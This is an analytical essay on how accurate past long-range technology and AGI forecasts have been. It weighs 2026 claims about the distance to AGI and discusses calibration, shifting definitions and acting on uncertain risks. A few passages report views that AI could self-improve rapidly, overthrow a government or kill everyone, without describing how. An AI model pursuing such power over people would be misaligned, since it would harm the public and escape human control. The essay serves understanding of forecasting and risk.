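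Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have progressed from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines." It's unclear whether a chess computer would count as a high-IQ machine. Other forecasts were precise, but nobody had kept the figures needed to check them. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so a grader can't tell a confident mistake from a tentative one. There was usually no simple prediction rule to compare the forecasts with, so there was no way to know whether the questions were hard.

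The forecasters also had little reason to be careful, since most of the exercises had no plan for checking the answers. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the best-known exercises ever went back to check. People who argue about long-range forecasting therefore tend to use anecdotes, citing a few old predictions that look prescient or a few that failed badly, depending on which side they take.

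The best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise questions about politics and economics up to 25 years ahead. When Tetlock published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, so "long-term" mostly meant three to five years. Muehlhauser found that the experts' accuracy declined toward chance over longer horizons, but by less than people suggest when they cite this work, as they often do, to show that experts do no better than chance five years out. It is also unclear how much questions about election results and defense budgets reveal about forecasts of a new technology.

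The AGI record has most of the same faults. Good was the only founder to give a range, and most of the forecasts with clear wording and stated probabilities covered one to three years. The 2016 survey of AI researchers, one of the few exceptions, collected probabilities for 32 defined tasks. Fifteen of the median forecasts were for exactly ten years, so those dates are only now arriving.

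## Today's claims about the distance to AGI

During 2026, people who had seen much the same AI systems estimated the distance to AGI at anything from zero to more than twenty years. In the spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI around 2050, while in September OpenAI's president said it had probably arrived. In November, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil discussed whether AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Other researchers think today's systems still lack some basic ability. Each of these claims resembles older forecasts whose results are known, some much more closely than others.

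### The evidence they share

In March 2025 the longest 50% time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would pass 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, in autumn 2028. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, it would get there in summer 2030. These dates are less than two years apart, which is too small a difference to explain why some people expect AGI in 2027 and others in 2050, so they must disagree about what an AI with a year-long time horizon could do.

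METR, the group behind these measurements, also tested models on tasks that call for judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers can't check answers to these tasks the way they can in mathematics and programming.

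The time horizon has also been hard to forecast and to measure. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. In March, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast. But METR had changed its tasks since March, and the March estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so nobody can tell whether the forecast or the correction was better.

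Data on work inside AI companies gives much lower figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with horizons based on data that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. The tasks that AI could complete with 80% success were 33 times as long in the extrapolation as at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as at Google. Naam estimated the extrapolated horizons from models' scores on a general index of tests, which may account for part of the gap. Even a gap a quarter as large would put AI about three doublings behind the extrapolation on real work, or eleven months at the current pace.

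The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), measures paid work more directly. It is the share of real freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The odds of success had risen from 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, which is almost five doublings. But the same source reported about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, so about half of the rise in percentage points depends on a single model.

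AI still makes mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) has 544 questions, developed from ones that people find easy but some model had answered wrongly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Their score would not have dropped if they had always failed the same few questions, so they sometimes fail at things they can do. This matters for long jobs, because a worker who gets each step right 97% of the time and never checks for mistakes will complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time.

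### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "a new generation of intelligence." Fried reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a press briefing that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Brockman said, "I think it might be about this model," and left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

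Reporters described OpenAI's position differently. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI considers Astra the likely start of AGI, while Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that the company isn't officially calling the model AGI. The claim had grown gradually. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was confident that the company knew how to build AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Before Astra's release, Brockman said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had "line of sight" to AGI. None of these statements included a date by which it could be judged wrong.

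OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." Astra's best scores are remarkable, but most don't measure performance at work. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's previous model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. On AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, Astra scored 41.4%.

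The Remote Labor Index is closer to the charter's wording, and Astra matched a professional on about a fifth of its projects, far short of outperforming people on most of them. This result isn't conclusive, because the figure comes from a competitor's table and freelance projects are only one kind of work. But in OpenAI's own launch post, three Anthropic models score higher than Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. If Astra's general ability makes it AGI, the case for calling those models AGI is at least as strong.

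Brockman's claim can be compared with past statements by company leaders, most of which were too early. His incentives are similar, and he may be generalizing from an unusual workplace, like Dario Amodei on written code. But Amodei and Elon Musk made promises with deadlines, whereas Brockman was describing the present. Benjamin Todd's rule of waiting up to three times as long as an executive promises doesn't help here, because Brockman's claim has no waiting period to multiply.

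If Brockman's belief rests on test scores, the founders' error about chess fits the reasoning better, but Astra has succeeded at far more than one game, which considerably weakens the comparison. The ARC-AGI-3 result is also the kind of evidence that Kokotajlo, Erdil and Cotra said in 2023 would bring their dates closer, since the test requires learning new games quickly. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said in OpenAI's post that Astra used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. However, these games are much simpler than commercial ones, and in November Erdil was still predicting only that AI would be able to beat any commercial video game by the following year.

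### The panel's 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and its superforecasters 2047, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Both groups thought that assumption 80% likely, so the experts' unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the unconditional chance to reach 50%, the chance given AGI this century has to reach 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065, which puts their unconditional median around 2057. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions, but quoting 2050 as the experts' even-odds date overstates their confidence in AGI.

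Although the panel gives a late date for AGI, its experts evidently think AI could transform society before it beats top professionals in every office occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked them how AI would rank by 2040 among the technologies of the past. On average, they gave a 35% chance that it would matter at least as much as agriculture, while their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of it by 2039.

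This forecast most resembles the AI Impacts surveys, which also asked a large group for a distant date. Their date for a Millennium Prize problem was 28 years too late, and their date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The method is much the same, so it would not be surprising if the panel's date also moved a long way. The direction is less certain, because the surveys' worst errors were about mathematics and language, while AGI as the panel defines it won't arrive until AI is good enough at the occupation where it improves most slowly.

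The panel's timing also resembles that of the 2022 persuasion tournament, whose participants gave their last answers a month before ChatGPT came out. The panel finished on May 11, 2026, so its members had not seen the Navier–Stokes solution, GPT-6 Astra or METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Those events might not have changed their answers much, but a forecast made in May can't show how experts judged them.

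### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November

On November 27, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) says they disagreed mainly over the chance of an "intelligence explosion" that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. In the conversation, Erdil himself said "10-20%" over the next three years.

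The idea is that AI could improve itself without more hardware. A company with a fixed number of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data could have its AI find more efficient ways to use both. This would produce better AI, which could then find further improvements. If each round makes the next one easier, the company might make ten years of progress in six months. But if good ideas get harder to find faster than the AI improves, progress would gradually stop. Erdil thinks the evidence so far does not justify high confidence that the process would continue for long.

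Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. After that, he expects weaknesses such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data to disappear quickly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports some evidence in his favor from METR, which assessed Anthropic and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. But METR was assessing a twofold speedup, and a twentyfold one may run into limits that the assessment didn't reveal.

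The gap between them has narrowed, mostly because Erdil's timelines have shortened. In April 2025, Erdil gave about a 10% chance that software progress would become ten times as fast for a few months within the following decade. Erdil now gives at least that chance to a more dramatic event within three years. An earlier interview with Patel has a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades," whereas Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040. Erdil argues for long timelines in this conversation but expects AGI well before the typical expert on the panel does.

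Patel's own view changed faster still. Early in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November, after three months of thinking about what AI's success in subjects where answers can be checked meant for AI research, Patel expected it by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). That same month Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, said that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year (Patel's interview *Paul Christiano*, 2026). These revisions are not independent, because Patel cites METR's assessment, talked with both of the others, and wrote the essay with help from someone who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

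*AI 2027* is by far the closest precedent for Kokotajlo's forecast, because it came from the same person and relied on the same feedback loop. So far it has been somewhat too early, with progress at 65% to 90% of the pace it described, although AI's contribution to research recently moved ahead of schedule. That is a good record on the progress leading up to automated research, but it is little evidence about the intelligence explosion, which the scenario placed in 2027. The only forecast of an explosion in the record whose date has passed is I.J. Good's from 1962, that machines would be designing better machines by 1978, and it was far too early. Good's forecast relied on the same mechanism as Kokotajlo's, but Good had no such machines to observe, whereas Kokotajlo can point to AI that already speeds up research.

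Erdil's current forecast most resembles Erdil's own from 2025, whose revenue predictions have proved too late. But Erdil has already moved the forecast considerably, so anyone who moves it further because of that error should first check that the 2040 date still depends on the same reasoning about revenue.

Events up to 2029 will be weaker evidence for either forecaster than their disagreement might suggest. Suppose Kokotajlo's figure is 55% and you trust both forecasters equally. Your trust in Kokotajlo should then rise from 50% to 73% if the explosion happens, and your trust in Erdil should rise to 64% if it doesn't. Neither outcome would come close to showing that the forecaster it counts against had reasoned badly.

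### The claim that a basic ability is missing

Several researchers think that AI systems do impressive work without being generally intelligent. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), interviewed two people who worked on AGI long before the term became fashionable. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than people after reading far less than they do, and would not need the entire internet. Ben Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it works faster than he does, but that it does nothing he couldn't do himself and has no creative spark. Most respondents to the AAAI's 2025 survey also doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough to reach AGI.

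These claims resemble those of Hubert Dreyfus, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, whose general criticisms held up much better than their examples. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of the 1960s, but LeCun's remark about the object on a table was proved wrong within about a year. The resemblance is close for Goertzel, who gives no test for his "creative spark", much as Marcus gave none for his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall. It is weaker for Bach, who names something researchers could measure by comparing how much text a model and a person need to learn the same skill.

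Bach's standard concerns how a system acquires its abilities, so an AI could do every job in the economy and still fail to meet it because the AI had trained on too much text. Someone could therefore accept everything Bach says and still expect AI to affect work or safety soon.

Patel does roughly that. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He thinks the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work is totally wrong. But he also expects automated AI research to fit so much progress into a year that AI will soon match the best human experts in every field. A missing ability is therefore a reason to deny that AGI is here, but it supports a late date only if there is also reason to think the ability will be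 slow to build.

### One system, several definitions

Whether Astra is AGI or far from it depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while early language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost any request. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued on this basis in 2023 that AGI had already arrived.

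| Standard for AGI | Who uses it | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Can attempt open-ended tasks beyond its direct training | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Meets it, as chatbots did in 2023 |
| Works autonomously and beats people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Brockman thinks it may. Its 21% on the Remote Labor Index suggests not |
| Beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of non-physical tasks, in every office occupation | The expert panel | Does not meet it |
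| Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project | Does not meet it |
| Learns and reasons better than people after less reading | Bach | Does not meet it |

Even a single survey can contain two standards for AGI. The panel's question used the 90th-percentile professional as its standard, but a footnote to the published results describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI that does a surgeon's paperwork or writes a lawyer's brief could meet the lower standard years before the higher one.

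Definitions have also changed. Musser writes that for decades the field redrew the line between human and machine intelligence after each advance, so that chess programs and chatbots always fell on the machine side. AI companies now have reasons to erase the line. If people keep raising the standard, forecasts of AGI will look too early even when AI does what the forecasters had in mind. But if companies lower it, bold forecasts will look accurate just because someone has announced success.

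The definition of AGI can greatly change a forecast's score. Suppose that in 2023 a forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and did not define it. If Brockman's statement counts as an arrival, the Brier penalty is 0.81. By the panel's definition, it will almost certainly be 0.01. The forecast would be among the worst or the best in the record, depending only on the definition.

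Some organizers have tried to solve the problem by naming a judge. The panel's AGI question depends on whether more than half of the panelists agree that AGI exists, and the 2022 tournament's question depends on what Nick Bostrom says by 2030. Both questions will have an answer, but forecasters have to predict the judges' standards as well as the technology, and those standards may shift after twenty more years of living with AI.

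Forecasters would disagree less if they stopped looking for a single moment when AGI arrives. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If that is right, separate dates for the automation of research, office work and physical work would be more useful than one date for AGI.

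Erdil made two predictions of that narrower kind in November. He expects that by 2027 AI will beat any video game on Steam, the main online store for computer games, and will control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had expected that by early 2022 a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee.

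## The risks of being too sure in either direction

We can sometimes tell that forecasters are too sure of themselves before anyone knows the answer. In November 2024, the AI security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030 (*You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini 2024). For half of them, which were yes-or-no questions, he asked for a probability. For the rest, he asked for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer.

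For one question, readers gave a range for the share of other entrants that the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. Carlini (2025) reported the following February that the ranges overlapped so little that at most half of them can be right, whatever the result. If the readers had judged their uncertainty well, about nine in ten of their ranges should contain the answer. Any reader could have guaranteed being right by answering 0% to 100%.

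A few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. OpenAI reached the top of that range in October 2025, more than a year before the earlier of Carlini's two dates. Other answers were probably wrong when they were given. Some readers thought the best AI would beat fewer than half of the contestants, though Carlini believes OpenAI's o1 could already have done better. By February, o3 ranked in the top 1% of people on the programming competition site CodeForces.

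Carlini left the grading for later, so his results so far show how narrow the ranges were but not how many missed. The ranges contradict one another whatever happens, so the overconfidence can't be explained by a single surprising event, which can make many well-calibrated people miss together. Carlini also saw the same overconfidence across the questions. The AI Digest participants judged their uncertainty better on test scores, though not on revenue. However, they were forecasting only one year ahead, while Carlini's readers were forecasting up to six.

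### Too narrow, or wrong about the direction

A forecaster's range can be too narrow even if it doesn't lean toward early or late dates. Suppose half of a group expects a test score between 30% and 40%, the other half expects one between 60% and 70%, and the score is 50%. The group's average guess is right, but the score falls outside every member's range. Raising or lowering all the guesses would not fix this, because the members need wider ranges. The same would be true of people who are certain of AGI in 2028 or certain of it in 2060 if AGI arrives in 2044.

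A wide range also protects a forecaster whose central guess is off. One statistical scoring rule, in which lower is better, takes the width of the range and adds a penalty if the answer falls outside it. For a 90% range, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the range missed. If the answer is 90, a range of 40 to 60 scores 20 + 20 × 30, or 620. A range of 5 to 95 has the same midpoint but scores only 90. A range of 0 to 100 scores 100 wherever the answer falls within it, so the rule also discourages ranges too wide to be informative.

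### If AGI comes later than expected

People who name a year for AGI lose credibility if it doesn't arrive by then, even if they never thought it more likely than not that it would. The title *AI 2027* made it easy to overlook that its authors' median estimates were later than 2027, and the AI Futures Project had to correct a *Guardian* article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity."

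Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, thought the title "AI 2027" sacrificed credibility for short-term attention. He said so in the comments on his forum post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected before publication, and that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better. Another commenter doubted that the title mattered, arguing that few people will hold it against the team if AI in late 2027 is plainly no ordinary technology, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have protected the team's credibility if AI looks ordinary then.

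In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* calls this the only official AGI date its author knew of from an AI company. If that date passes without such a system, officials may discount the next warning, even if it is correct.

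Predicting AGI too early also leads to bad decisions about careers and money. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, recalls that in 2017 a couple of leading AI safety researchers argued that AGI might be five years away. He thinks they were remarkably insightful about the importance of scaling but expected AGI too soon. A student who passed up a five-year doctorate because of that forecast would have lacked that training in 2022, when AGI still had not arrived.

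Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw AI-risk work at the funder Open Philanthropy from 2016 to 2022, recalls similar pressure over grants. Many of those with the shortest timelines wanted more money for technical research and less effort on policy. Some wanted to fund almost anything that could plausibly absorb money. Karnofsky doesn't wish he had done more of that, even if AGI turns out to be a year away. Funders who spend heavily because of a predicted date may also cut too much after it passes, as they did in what many histories call the first AI winter.

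### If AGI comes sooner than expected

In 2015 Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended an effective altruism conference. He thought of the movement as people who bought malaria nets and campaigned for caged hens, but most of the people he met wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in an article that he feared they were neglecting the world's poorest people for a technology that didn't exist. Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, he called it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong.

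He blames two habits of thought. First, he assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. They weren't, but he now thinks these groups are worse at prediction than he supposed, or less interested in it. Second, he distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He found it hard to imagine an AI that could outsmart people, but he could take driverless cars seriously because companies were already testing them. The carmakers' predicted dates for those cars turned out to be years too early.

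The people he met used the time to prepare. Chris Olah more or less founded the study of how neural networks work internally and co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell later shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude, and Buck Shlegeris founded the safety group Redwood Research. Someone who waited for banks and insurers to take notice would have started years later.

Matthews now works for Open Philanthropy, under its new name, so he has some reason to think well of this community. His mistake was to dismiss the possibility, though he doesn't claim that he should have adopted its members' exact views, which differed widely. Today he is extremely sceptical when he hears a prediction of 30% annual economic growth, but in 2015 he would have rejected it outright. The difference matters because a probability of a few percent can justify a precaution that a probability of zero can't. His other lesson,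 that he should trust this community's forecasts much more, is harder to apply to AGI because its members give such different dates.

People can also protect a belief that AGI is far away by deciding that each new achievement doesn't count, and shifting definitions make this easier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had been sceptical too, but he changed his mind during the pandemic and took a position at OpenAI. Critics ridiculed him, saying GPT-3 was no different from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson says he didn't look for "convoluted reasons why it didn't matter or count." Some reasons for discounting a result are good, but they are more convincing from someone who gave them before the result came in.

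### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's timelines

In December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy of letting an unfounded belief that AGI was distant determine its grants. His main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which put the median date for transformative AI about 30 years away. He also cited a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky had a stake in this, since Open Philanthropy's staff had told him that such views would affect MIRI's chances of funding.

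Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and when somebody could afford it. She based the first estimate on several comparisons with biology. A comparison with what a human brain processes in a lifetime gave about 10^28 operations with 2020 methods, while a comparison with the whole of evolution gave about 10^41, ten trillion times as many. Kokotajlo recalls changing the inputs in her spreadsheet to ones he found more plausible and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, people must be choosing inputs to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had instead changed his intuitions. Either way, a careful user can move the model's answer by 20 years by adjusting it, so it is a poor basis for confidence in one date.

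Some replies disputed Yudkowsky's account of what people had believed. His charge extended to effective altruists in Oxford, but the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had kept the results of a 2017 exercise in which eight researchers at the university's Future of Humanity Institute plotted their forecasts for AGI. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, 16 years earlier than Cotra's 2050. But a researcher whose group Open Philanthropy had funded agreed that "about 30 years" was a fair summary of the organization's view around 2020.

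Karnofsky replied that the median hadn't determined the grants. He had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, which "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action," and had spent a lot of time asking what to fund if AGI were ten, five or three years away. He had acknowledged on his blog, Cold Takes, that there was no robust expert consensus for even a 10% chance by 2036. He now thinks AGI is more likely than not by about 2031, so his earlier dates look too late to him as well.

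Yudkowsky had rejected this defense in advance. He compared the situation to a sinking ship where one person shouts for everyone to get to the lifeboats, while someone in an expensive suit announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink within a week. Even if the funder acted on the 10%, its respectable, long median estimate may have reassured everybody else.

The replies are fairly convincing about the grants, though many come from people who worked for Open Philanthropy or received its money. To settle the matter, someone would have to check which grants made sense only if AGI was decades away. The replies answer the complaint about reassurance less well. No one can yet say that the 30-year median was wrong, either. Matthew Barnett pointed out that Cotra was forecasting AI that could make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year, and he still expected that around 2045.

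### Probability and precaution

Karnofsky's case for acting on a 10% chance depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A 10% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 10. A precaution that fully prevents the loss is worth up to 10, and one that halves the chance is worth up to 5.

If a full precaution costs 8 and prevents a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, buying it is right, because going without it costs 10 on average. It will still probably look like a waste of money afterwards, since nine times out of ten the loss would not have happened anyway.

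Officials who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on some precautions. If one thinks the chance of a loss is 10% and another thinks it is 50%, both should pay for any precaution that would fully prevent the loss and costs less than 10% of it. They need to settle their disagreement only when such a precaution costs between 10% and 50% of the loss.

The size of a possible loss is not a reason to exaggerate its probability. Suppose an adviser believes the chance of losing 100 is 10% but reports 50% because the loss would be so terrible. The listener multiplies 50% by 100 and agrees to pay 40 for a precaution worth 10. This counts the size of the loss twice, once in the adviser's inflated probability and again in the listener's calculation. If the adviser instead reports 2% to seem respectable, the listener will turn down a precaution that costs 5, even though it is worth 10.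 People also use the same probability for other decisions, such as whether to start a doctorate or how much to save for old age, where acting as if AGI were near could be the worse mistake.

Precautions can do harm, and a warning about AI could do more harm than good if it speeds up the race it is meant to slow. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post described a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy, who took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj's reply to Matthews, raises the possibility that the early warnings left the world worse off.

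Some precautions are useful whether AGI comes early or late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of safety research aimed at an early AGI, which also trains people who can work on other problems if AGI comes late. Detailed plans that rely on today's techniques are most valuable if AGI comes early. But some work that would help only if AGI comes late has to start now, so postponing all of it until the early forecast dates have passed would lose some of the benefit.

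### Habits that limit both errors

Forecasters can learn from a forecast only if it could turn out wrong. Carlini complains that people say "AIs can never reason" instead of making a claim that events could refute, such as that no AI will ever beat a human at Go. A deadline is just as important. The State of AI Report argues that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast" to defend counting a prediction as a miss when it came true after its deadline.

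Even careful forecasters find that their wording was too loose. The Planned Obsolescence blogger had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After a run of AI proofs, she decided the prediction had clearly failed, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

It also helps to write down in advance what would change the forecast, and by how much. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance might decide that a score above 80% on the Remote Labor Index by the end of 2027 would raise this to 40%, and that any lower score would reduce it to 15%. Weighted by the chance of each result, the two figures have to average 20%, which they do if the high score has a 20% chance. Writing them down makes it harder to dismiss the score later.

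Forecasters get almost no feedback on their AGI forecasts, so they need to practice on questions that resolve sooner. Prieto (2022) describes how Open Philanthropy's staff make predictions about their grants, such as a 70% chance that a project will reach its first milestone within a year, and later check the results. Carlini offered to email his readers every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their forecasts.

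A forecaster's record should include dull predictions as well as striking ones. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series, found that most of the predictions it graded had overestimated AI. But it cautions that people who make notable short-range predictions are more likely to expect impressive progress. A forecaster who records only exciting predictions will have a similarly skewed record.

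Some people, like the speakers at the 2018 talk, can't publish their forecasts. A commenter who read about the talk wished that such people would publish a hash instead, a short code that a computer calculates from the forecast's text. Other people can't work out the forecast from the hash, but the forecaster can reveal the text years later and prove that it hasn't changed.
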